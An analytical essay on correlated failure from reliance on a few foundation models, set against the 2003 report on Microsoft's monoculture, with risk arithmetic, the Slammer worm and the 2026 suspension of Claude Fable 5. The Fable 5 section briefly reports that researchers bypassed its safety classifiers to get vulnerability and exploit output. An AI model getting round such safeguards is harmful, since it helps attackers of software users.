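# Dependence on a few foundation models and the software monoculture argument

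## What correlated failure is, and why spreading risk helps

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained once on broad data and then used as the base for many products. The company that trains it, called its developer, usually sells access over the internet. Training a leading model costs so much that most organisations use or build on someone else's instead. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, and found that 63% of the firms ran internal workflows on outside models.

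Sharing a supplier is common and usually cheap and convenient, but it becomes a problem when the supplier fails. If thousands of organisations build on three or four models, can one fault hit all of them at once, and does anyone able to prevent it have a reason to consider the full harm? Seven security experts asked much the same about Microsoft's software in 2003.

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that they share the same flaws. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, define algorithmic monoculture more strictly, as a single algorithm making every decision of a certain type. They also warn against settling the matter by a "quick analogy with agriculture", where one blight can destroy a whole crop. That seems right, because whether AI customers face a similar risk depends on what they have in common and how it fails.

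Failures are correlated when they tend to happen together because they share a cause. For example, if a developer ships a faulty update to a model, 500 products built on it may misbehave that afternoon. In a cascade failure, by contrast, each system that fails makes others fail, as with a computer worm. Cutting the links between systems can stop a worm, but it does not fix a flaw that every system already has. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this mathematically for fleets of AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as answer questions. In their model, dividing a fleet into segments limits contagion, but the average loss in the worst cases never drops below a certain floor, however many agents the fleet has, because they all run on one foundation model. Their numbers are illustrative, so they do not show how large that floor would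 be in practice.

Engineers distinguish redundancy, which means having spare copies of the same thing, from diversification, which means relying on things that differ enough not to fail for the same reason. A customer that runs one model in two data centres can keep working if either loses power, but if the model misreads a certain kind of invoice, both copies will misread it. Diversification is most valuable where there is systemic risk, the risk that many parties fail at once and the system they belong to stops working. For example, if most banks failed in the same week, payments would stop for everybody.

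### What customers can share

Two organisations that use AI may share a provider, the company whose servers answer their requests. An outage, legal order or bankruptcy affecting that provider can cut off both on the same day, even when nothing is wrong with the model. A contract with a second provider guards against this.

Customers may also share a model, with the same updates and the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves). A flaw in the weights reaches customers by every route the model does, and there are often several. The investment firm a16z, which holds a stake in OpenAI, reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* that 78% of the chief information officers it surveyed had OpenAI models in production, some directly and some through cloud companies. Models are even less tied to a single provider when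 they are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and host them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined hosted open-weight models and found that a few model families received a large share of the requests. A customer using one of those families can switch providers and still be exposed to the same flaw.

Finally, customers of rival developers may end up with systems that behave alike, because the developers trained their models on overlapping data with similar methods. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a separate risk from dependence on a few suppliers, in which agents from different firms may settle on similar strategies without any agreement between the firms. Adding a second supplier may do little to reduce this risk. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from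 different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

### A thousand firms

To see what spreading risk does, suppose 1,000 firms use AI and each model has a 1% chance per year of a failure that stops every firm using it.

If all 1,000 firms use one model that has a 1% chance of failing each year, the expected number of firms that fail per year is 10. But on average, no firms fail in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 stop in the remaining year.

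If the firms instead divide equally among ten models that fail independently, the expected number of stopped firms is still 10. The chance that at least one model fails rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, but when that happens, nearly always 100 firms stop. The chance that two or more models fail in the same year is about 0.4%, and the chance that all ten do is one in a hundred billion billion.

So the firms as a group have swapped a rare total failure for more frequent partial ones, with the same average number of failures. That is worth doing only if 1,000 simultaneous failures are more than ten times as bad as 100, which they often are. If a tenth of the country's payroll companies stop, the rest can take on the urgent work, but if all of them stop, nobody can. Repair also takes longer because everyone is waiting for the same engineers. Ordinary risk-spreading, as in insurance, leaves the expected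 loss unchanged and so appeals only to people who dislike risk. But in the model of network attacks in *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, uniform software has a higher expected loss than mixed software, so mixing benefits even firms that are indifferent to risk.

The general case needs one formula. For M equally used models, the variance of the share of firms that fail is

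p(1 − p) [1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ]

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its expected value, so a high variance means that very bad years are possible even when the average year is mild. The symbol p is the chance that any one model fails in the year, 1% in the example, and p(1 − p) is the variance when everyone uses a single model. If M models fail independently, the variance falls to 1/M of that. The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two models, and the term (1 − 1/M)ρ is the amount added when failures are correlated. Once one model has failed, the chance that a given other model fails in the same year is p + ρ(1 − p). This equals p when ρ is 0, so a failure in one model is no evidence about the others, and it rises to 1 when ρ is 1, so the models always fail together. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.5, it is 50.5%.

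The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is measured in firms. For the 1,000 firms, with an average of 10 failures in every case, the standard deviations are as follows.

| Number of models (M) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | 57 | 63 | 81 | 96 |
| 10 | 31 | 43 | 74 | 95 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 | 71 | 94 |

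With independent models, going from one to a hundred cuts the spread by nine-tenths. With ρ at 0.9 the same increase barely reduces it, and at ρ = 1 it has no effect, since the bracket in the formula equals 1 whatever M is. Even a modest correlation limits the benefit, because the bracket cannot fall below ρ however many models there are. At ρ = 0.1, any number of models reduces the spread no more than ten independent ones would, and at ρ = 0.5, no more than two would.

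Researchers who test models side by side often report the co-failure rate, the share of tasks on which every model in a group is wrong. It rises with both ρ and p. Two models that are each wrong 40% of the time will both be wrong on 16% of tasks by chance alone, so a high co-failure rate does not by itself prove a shared cause.

The example also assumes that p is the same for every model and does not change, and there are reasons to doubt both. A heavily used model gets more scrutiny, and a fault that one customer reports gets fixed for all, which lowers p. But it is also a more attractive target. Nagaraj and Lee show that if an attacker's prize grows with the number of agents on a model while the cost of the attack does not, the risk to the whole system also grows with the number of agents.

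### The private choice and the common cost

Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, quantified the conflict between choosing the most accurate model and spreading risk for farms that take fertiliser advice from software. Each farm does best individually by picking the most accurate model, but if every farm picks it, its errors push the same way across the region. Belgaid adds a penalty that grows with the square of the combined error. Belgaid then spread the farms over the three most accurate models for each crop, keeping average prediction error no more than 10% above the best model's.

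Across five Moroccan cereal systems, dividing farms among the models reduced the total modelled loss by 11% to 42% when the models' common errors were independent. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the reduction shrank to between 1% and 16%, and from 0.95 upwards it was negligible. With no added penalty for failing together, dividing farms equally among the models increased the loss, because some farms got worse advice with no benefit in return. Belgaid assumed the size of the penalty and the correlations rather than measuring them, so the percentages are not forecasts for farming. They do show that the case for diversity depends on how much worse it is to fail together and how differently the models fail.

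The penalty in Belgaid's model is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose choice causes it. No single farm has a reason to include it, because one farm's switch barely changes the total. Similarly, managers choosing an AI model for their firm compare quality and price, while the harm their choice adds to a general failure falls mostly on others. The developer will consider its own lost sales and damaged reputation, but not automatically the losses of its customers' customers. In a related result, Nagaraj and Lee find that firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention when each decides alone, and that the shortfall grows with how far harm can spread.

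### How concentrated the use of models is

Nobody has a full count of who uses which model. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market for foundation models "highly oligopolistic" and says that data on market shares are hard to obtain. It also reports that between January 2024 and April 2026 the number of developers of language models rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. Customers have more choice, but they may still rely on the same few models.

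Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an index of 1,149 from usage on 20 July 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many providers. The largest provider had 19%. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration, in this case 8.7. That number can stand in for M in the variance formula. If failures were independent, OpenRouter's customers would have their risk spread nearly as well as the firms with ten models.

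There are two reasons not to rely on this. Akimitsu describes the data as a snapshot of a single platform, and a platform built for switching between models is likely to attract customers who switch. The unit of measurement also matters. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found the market consolidating, with concentration by developer up 72%, when it weighted use by dollars instead of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

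Figures on paying customers look much more concentrated. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 2026, among businesses using the payments company Ramp, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid any AI company at all. At least 28.6% therefore paid both, or about half of the firms that paid for AI. Paying both does not give a firm a backup if it writes its code with one model and answers its customers with the other. If each model independently has a 1% chance of failing in a year, using both this way nearly doubles the chance of some failure. The Ramp figures record which providers a company pays, not how much it uses them, and the companies are mostly American, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out.

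In finance, 69% of the Cambridge survey's respondents used OpenAI, 47% Google and 32% Anthropic, and five providers accounted for over 80% of the models in use. The survey lists Microsoft separately, at 22%, but Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, so some respondents who named different suppliers probably depend on the same model. Conversely, people who name the same product may have used different models. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found OpenAI's systems in 60% of 3,575 mathematics manuscripts that reported using AI, but labels such as "ChatGPT" cover several model versions.

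Indirect dependence is even harder to count. A company may buy accounting software built on a foundation model without ever signing a contract with the model's developer. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) examines the rules meant to keep British financial firms running through disruptions. Its main concern about concentration is that each firm's choice of supplier can be reasonable while the sector as a whole builds up a dependence that no firm can see from its own position or fix with its own controls.

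## The 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance

In September 2003, seven computer security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that the world's computers had become too alike to be safe. They blamed Microsoft's near-monopoly in operating systems, the software on which a computer's other programs run. The comparison with farming monocultures was not new. Two years later, Geer wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the group had invented nothing and was only the first to put the whole argument in one place. Some steps of the argument have much better support than others.

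### Why identical computers fail together

Geer and colleagues began with society's dependence on networked computers, which by 2003 coordinated power grids, banks, air traffic control and emergency services. They thought an attack could threaten a whole country in only two ways. The first was to disable a unique and indispensable machine, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, but a government knows which machines those are and can pay experts to guard them. The second was to start a cascade failure, in which each captured computer attacks others. This kind of attack threatens ordinary desktops, which are too numerous to guard and mostly belong to people who know little about security. The number of networked computers was also growing by 50% a year, and computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months. They estimated that if attackers kept control of a constant fraction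 of these machines, the computing power available to them would double every ten months.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, usually through a particular flaw, and the attempt fails if the computer lacks that flaw. Many attempts would fail in a varied population of computers. But Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another estimate put its market share above 97%, so a worm's author could expect nearly every computer to have the same flaws. The Nimda worm could spread through any of five such flaws, which made patching less effective. If owners had fixed each flaw on 80% of machines, independently of the others, two-thirds of the machines would still have had at least one of them unpatched.

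Geer and colleagues thought redundancy would do little against a worm, because a spare Windows computer has the same flaws as the one it replaces. They argued that only diversification could limit a cascade of failures, just as a farmer who plants several crops does not lose all of them to one blight.

Customers might have diversified on their own if leaving Microsoft had been easy. Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft had deliberately made it hard by connecting its programs to Windows and to each other through interfaces that it did not document and could change at will. Competitors could not write compatible replacements, and a company with years of files in Office formats could not easily move them to other software. Even a company willing to switch still had to exchange documents with everyone who had stayed with Microsoft. The group noted that Apple had built its Safari browser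 around an easily replaced component, and cited this as evidence that none of Microsoft's approach was technically necessary.

They also believed that Microsoft's products had unusually many flaws, but their evidence for this is thinner. They used a rule of thumb that a program's complexity grows with the square of its length. Microsoft's operating systems were four to six times as long as competitors' systems, so the group took as a "default assumption" that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. They offered no count of actual flaws to support this estimate.

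The report's point about repairs is stronger. Microsoft had issued 39 patches that year by 16 September, or about one every six days, and patches to such complex code often created new faults. Many home users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems did not dare install a patch casually. Flaws therefore remained on users' computers long after Microsoft had released patches for them.

### How fast and how far Slammer spread

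Geer and colleagues' example of an old flaw left unpatched was the one exploited by Slammer, a worm that appeared on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft released the patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed the worm's spread in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, using traffic recorded by several networks, including an otherwise unused one at the University of Wisconsin that logged everything it received.

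Slammer fit in a single 404-byte message. An infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the networks, but the worm still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began to block the traffic within the hour, which eased the congestion but did not limit the infection because most vulnerable machines were already infected.

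These measurements support the claim that a cascade can spread faster than anyone can respond, but they support the claim about reach less well. Geer and colleagues wrote that Nimda and Slammer attacked "millions" of Windows computers, while Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer. Moore and colleagues stress that the true number was higher, but think Slammer probably infected fewer machines than Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 in 2001. Only computers running Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, or its desktop version had the flaw, so Windows' share of the desktop market does not explain Slammer's spread.

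The Slammer worm did its damage by overloading networks and contained no instruction to destroy data. Its victims included people whose own computers it never infected. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) lists emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network among the systems affected.

Less common software can also be vulnerable to fast worms. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour. Slammer picked addresses at random, so with half as many vulnerable machines it would have found targets half as often, and the number of infected machines would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5. It would still have finished spreading before anyone could react. The other machines would have escaped infection, but the worm's traffic would still have congested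 their networks.

### The remedies and their reception

Geer and colleagues opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies and the same uniform computers. They wanted to enable customers to leave by requiring Microsoft to publish the specifications of the main interfaces in Windows and Office. Microsoft would also have to release Office for Linux and the Mac with equal features, or document its protocols well enough for others to write alternatives. They proposed that governments set an example in their own purchasing, and that no operating system run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They thought this cap would make the monoculture risk moot.

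Geer and colleagues' remaining proposals concerned who pays for security failures. If a worm spreads from one company's unpatched computers and brings down someone else's network, neither the company nor Microsoft automatically bears that loss, which makes it an externality. They wanted people harmed by security flaws to have an effective right to sue, and insurance premiums or penalties to reflect how much would still work if the dominant system failed entirely. They held suppliers responsible for the failure of any monoculture they kept in place by locking customers in.

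The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was not neutral. The trade group had warned about Microsoft during the American antitrust case of the 1990s and had urged the European Union to act. In its introduction to the report, the association accuses Microsoft of designing software to shut out competitors illegally, but also states that the authors reached their conclusions independently.

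Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @stake because of the report. According to the digital rights group EDRi, the firm's explanation was that he had released the report without its approval. Microsoft was a major customer of @stake at the time, according to *OpenSSL*, a 2014 post by chicksdaddy on the technology news site Slashdot.

In June 2004 Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, at the annual technical conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals. In his opening speech, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004), Geer admitted that escaping the monoculture would be expensive and difficult. Charney focused on that weakness. According to CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, an account by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, Charney argued that Windows computers already varied more than most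 people thought, and that dividing the market equally between two systems would cost a great deal and achieve little. Attackers would learn to write worms for both systems, or would target only one, since Slammer had caused widespread disruption by infecting under 0.2% of the machines on the internet.

The security engineer Crispin Cowan had made a more general version of this point a year earlier, in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* (Cowan, 2003). He wrote that variety helps against random, independent faults, but that an intelligent attacker can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. The defender also spends about twice as much to run both. If Cowan is right, a second system gives the defender no relative advantage over an attacker. The objection does not apply to accidents such as faulty updates, though, because nobody is trying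 to defeat the backup.

The audience voted before and after the debate. Geer lost some support but kept a clear majority. Felten voted for both sides both times, agreeing with Geer that monoculture was dangerous and with Charney that its critics had no compelling remedy.

Felten suspected that a properly competitive market would correct the problem, since customers gain by moving to software that attackers ignore. *Software diversity*, a later paper by Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, gives less reason for optimism. It models the choice as a game between two computer owners who use the same program and have one alternative. Suppose that each owner loses 10 by sharing a program's flaws and 4 by switching. Either owner then does better to switch if the other stays. If they cannot agree on who should move, the equilibrium is for each to stay with a probability of (10 + 4)/(2 × 10), or 70%. Both stay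 49% of the time, and both switch to the same alternative 9% of the time. They therefore share flaws in 58% of cases, even though the loss from switching is less than half the loss from shared flaws. Neti and colleagues conclude that a good choice of software is not enough without some coordination.

### Geer's estimate for a single firm

In December 2005 Geer tried to work out how little risk per computer a large organisation can tolerate. Let x be the probability that any one computer catches an infection during the period of threat, and let y be the number of computers. The chance that a given computer stays clean is 1 − x. If infections are independent, the chance that all of them stay clean is (1 − x)ʸ, and the chance that at least one catches something is

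1 − (1 − x)ʸ

If each of a firm's y computers has an independent chance x of infection, the chance that at least one gets infected is 1 − (1 − x)^y. Geer set this equal to one half and solved for x, which gives x = 1 − 0.5^(1/y). A firm with 5,000 computers therefore has an even chance of at least one infection when each computer's chance is 0.00014, or about 1 in 7,200. For a firm with 100,000 computers, the figure is 1 in 144,000.

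Geer then assumed that the infection would spread to every computer inside the firm, because many networks had strong outer defences and few internal ones. An even chance of one infection therefore meant an even chance that the whole firm would be infected. With about 25 million sites on the internet, about 3,400 infected sites would be enough to give the 5,000-seat firm even odds of infection if each employee visited one site at random.

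Elsewhere in the article, Geer estimated that attackers controlled about 15% of all desktops. He assumed 30,000 new infections a day, 100 days before repair and 200 million computers, but those numbers give 1.5%. Readers pointed out the error in comments on *Monocultures and Operating Systems* (Schneier, 2005), a blog post that recommended the article.

A commenter there called Joe A raised a deeper problem. Multiplying (1 − x) by itself 5,000 times is valid only if infections are independent, and in a monoculture they are not. Company computers typically have the same software and patches, so an attack tends to work on all of them or on none. Suppose each computer still has a 1 in 7,200 chance of infection, but the computers come in groups of 100 that always catch an infection together. The firm then has 50 independent chances of infection instead of 5,000, and the probability that any computer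 is infected falls from 50% to 0.7%. If all 5,000 always catch it together, the probability is 1 in 7,200. The average number of computers infected from outside is about 0.7 in every case. Correlation makes infections of the firm rarer but larger, as it did for the 1,000 firms that shared one AI model.

So Geer's formula overstates the risk of a first infection in the uniform firms he meant to warn. Joe A still agreed with Geer's conclusion, but the formula gives it little support, because a firm with a mixture of operating systems and the same x would have the same even chance of an infection. Uniformity is harmful after the first infection, which can then spread to every other machine.

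Another commenter, Filias Cupio, suggested addressing that stage by putting firewalls between parts of the network. If the 5,000-seat firm had ten sealed segments, an outside infection would still enter somewhere half the time, but each segment would have only a 6.7% chance of being hit. The firm would therefore lose an average of 6.7% of its computers instead of 50%. Using ten different operating systems could limit a worm in the same way, but it would cost more because the firm would have to support all ten.

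### The case for standardising

About two months after the report appeared, Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft argued that diversity costs more than its advocates admit. In an exchange with Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), he pointed out that organisations standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that security is only one consideration. A company that uses two systems may have to write its in-house applications twice. Airlines, he argued, similarly standardise their fleets to save money, rather than flying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. He argued that the biological comparison also supports standardisation, since very different organisms share the same basic chemistry because it is efficient. Computers, likewise, can have common interfaces and varied defences, such as different firewalls and antivirus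 programs.

The airline comparison is a good guide to what one organisation should buy but a weaker one for a country. If each airline standardises on a different manufacturer, a defect grounds some airlines and passengers can rebook with the others. The 50% cap would have applied to a whole industry, so each company could still have run a single system. Lock-in would have made this expensive, because companies on different systems still have to exchange files. That is why Geer and colleagues also wanted open interfaces.

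In *MJR on Linux/OSS* (2005), Marcus Ranum, another security engineer, called the whole idea of a software monoculture "ridiculous" for the time being. He cited the many versions of Linux as evidence that administration costs rise sharply as systems become more varied. He also thought that computers running the same operating system were less alike than they seemed. When Ranum debated one of the report's authors again in 2010, he argued, according to a summary by the security research firm Securosis, that organisations install patches at different speeds and that many systems are only loosely connected to the rest.

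Ranum's opponent in the second debate was Bruce Schneier, who by then agreed with much of Ranum's argument. Schneier's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) still called monocultures dangerous but identified three flaws in the 2003 report, which he had co-signed.

Schneier argued that computers are not as uniform as potatoes. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, at most 1%, because the rest had different firewalls, antivirus software, patches or settings. He also thought the 2003 analysis had played down the drawbacks of diversity, since one system locked down by experts is far safer than two systems run by people who know neither well. A couple of alternatives also add too little variety to matter. South American farmers grew hundreds of kinds of potato, whereas a company might manage two operating systems, and Schneier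 wrote that "two is little better than one". A mixed network can even be less secure, because an attacker who needs only one way in can target the weakest component.

Schneier's last argument holds for a single network but is too pessimistic about a whole economy. If the 1,000 firms split between two suppliers that fail independently instead of sharing one, the standard deviation of yearly failures falls from 99 firms to 70, and the chance that all 1,000 stop in the same year falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. These gains depend on the suppliers failing independently, and attackers can target both.

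The other difficulty is finding enough alternatives. Bradner (2004) called the monoculture warning "accurate but irrelevant". If an organisation spread its machines over ten vendors whose systems shared no code, one flaw would endanger only about a tenth of them, but Bradner estimated that it would be next to impossible to find more than three operating systems. And if customers did move to a less common system, attackers might follow them. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg said that viruses had regularly plagued Macintosh users when Apple had a double-digit share of the market, and concluded that monoculture had nothing to do with it. But if attackers pursue popular systems, the worst attacks are likely to be on the most popular one, which is close to what Geer and colleagues feared.

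### Making copies of one program differ

A second operating system is an expensive way to get variety, and researchers had begun to look for cheaper ones. A post on Felten's blog, Freedom to Tinker (2004), raised the possibility of keeping the advantages of compatibility while reducing the drawbacks of monoculture. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that this was feasible and concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which software introduces small differences into each copy of a program, was "a very sensible defense".

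Their argument grew out of an October 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to run virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reported the findings, which depend on the kind of attack.

A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how someone set up a computer. A monoculture helps prevent these attacks because experts can design one careful configuration and use it everywhere, while an organisation with varied systems will almost certainly have a badly configured machine somewhere. A technology attack exploits an error in the software itself, and a monoculture makes this worse because every machine has the same error. A trust attack starts from one captured machine and abuses the trust that other machines on its network place in it. Diversity can help the attacker here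 because a network with several kinds of machine has several kinds of flaw, and the attacker needs only one to get in.

Based on these differences, Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with its standard configuration and to use automated diversity against the technology attacks that attackers would then turn to. Their case for standardising depends on configuration attacks being common, which the participants believed but had no data to confirm.

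The best-known technique is address space randomisation, which Microsoft built into Windows Vista. Each computer loads the same program but places its parts at different, random locations in memory. An attacker often has to know exactly where something is stored to take over a program, so an attack that works on one copy will probably crash another after a few instructions. Users still see the same program on every machine, and support staff have only one product to learn. By 2006 Geer felt "total vindication" about the direction Microsoft had taken, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

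Birman and Schneider acknowledged limits to this protection. It works only with some probability, and it turns a takeover into a crash, which helps little where the system has to keep running. Most importantly, it changes how a program is stored but not what the program does. Every randomised copy therefore shares any flaw in the design, such as an email standard that allows messages to run code. This matters for foundation models, because shuffling where a model's weights sit in memory would not change its answers.

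### What happened to the worms

The monoculture persisted. Geer saw no rush to diversify by the end of 2005, and Windows still had 91% of desktops in 2011, according to data from Neti and colleagues. Yet the general collapse that critics of monoculture feared had not come by the time of Schneier and Ranum's rematch. Securosis argued that companies had become better at recovering from attacks than at preventing them, so they restored their data, patched the flaw and carried on. It also argued that attackers increasingly wanted to steal data unnoticed, and a worm that disables millions of machines gets noticed. A reader replied that this depended on attackers' motives and that the monoculture risk might return in a war, when the aim would be to destroy.

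Large worms continued to appear after the report. In May 2017 WannaCry spread around the world through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Slammer had also used a flaw that was already patched. Concern about monoculture also extended from operating systems to components inside many companies' products. A 2014 Slashdot post by chicksdaddy described Geer's continued warnings, and its headline called OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, the new face of monoculture. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, with no worm involved.

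This record weakens the 2003 report's case for urgency more than its logic. If the chance of a general collapse had been 50% a year, the probability of seven quiet years up to 2010 would have been below 1%. At 10% a year it would have been 48%, so a quiet period of that length cannot rule out a serious risk. It does show that a dominant product with many flaws is not enough to cause such a collapse. Someone or something must also trigger the same flaw nearly everywhere before people can repair it, and varied defences, patches and the attackers' own interests all made that less likely.

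### Six premises to test on foundation models

The 2003 argument rests on six premises. Three of them are enough to make many customers fail together, namely that one product has a high market share, that its copies share the same flaws, and that a common trigger can set those flaws off. A fourth is that failure can spread from victim to victim, so a problem that starts in one place can become general. The last two, that customers are locked in and that some of the costs of failure fall on others, explain why customers and suppliers might leave the risk in place.

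1. One product has a very high share. For Windows this was 94% to 97%, depending on the measure. For AI the relevant share could belong to a developer, a particular model or a cloud company that sells several models.

2. Everyone who uses the product has the same flaws. Windows computers ran much of the same code, though their settings and defences differed. Customers who use the same model share its weights, and the open question is whether customers of competing models share errors too.

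3. A single trigger can reach all of them. For Slammer it was one short message that worked on every unpatched copy of SQL Server. An AI equivalent might be an update, a legal order or a piece of text that misleads the model wherever it appears.

4. Failure spreads from victim to victim. Geer and colleagues put cascades at the centre of their case, and most of their evidence concerns worms. If an AI failure reaches every customer directly from the developer, firewalls between customers cannot stop it, but neither does it gain strength as it goes.

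5. Customers cannot easily leave. Undocumented interfaces and Office files held Microsoft's customers in place. The test for a foundation model is how much time and money it takes to move a working product to another one, and how much worse the product becomes.

6. Much of the cost falls on others. The owner of an unpatched computer did not pay for the cash machines that Slammer's traffic put out of service, and Microsoft did not have to count that loss when it decided how carefully to write SQL Server. For AI, the corresponding losses are those of people who depend on a developer's customers and have no contract with the developer.

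## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, became unavailable to every customer in the world within hours of a letter from the US government. Nobody had attacked the model's users, and their own systems were working normally. The letter was a real example of a single trigger that reaches everyone at once, as the 2003 monoculture argument requires.

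### From launch to return

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, to defend software against attack. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, previously Anthropic's top publicly available model. The Indian Express reported that Fable 5 outperformed all other public models in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI.

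At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under American law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Steptoe explained that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all affected foreign users to keep the models available. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

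Customers who bought Fable 5 through another company lost it too, because the order applied to the model itself. Amazon Web Services, which resells Claude models, confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot assistant lets programmers choose among many models, suspended Fable 5 the same day. By 9:59pm, according to AI Central's *Grounded*, software that called either model received an error message pointing to Opus 4.8.

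On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on 1 July and to the cloud resellers later. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the bypass that prompted the order in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

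### The disputed reason

The government's letter cited national security without giving details, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported that they could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. There may have been other motives. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* relays press reports that officials believed a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and feared that foreign rivals could copy its abilities.

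Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" a problem that was "easily resolved", according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government gave no detailed public explanation, so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

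### What customers did

Most individual users could switch in minutes. In Claude's own apps, new conversations opened in the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while existing Fable 5 conversations ended with an error, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Copilot users could still choose the other Claude models. The Next Web reported that developers evaluating Fable 5 went back to GPT-5.5 or older Opus models, and called this a significant downgrade for coding. Software with Fable 5's name written into its code stopped working until someone changed the code.

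The best measurements of where usage went come from OpenRouter. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each developer's weekly share of the tokens that customers sent to models.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
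| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |

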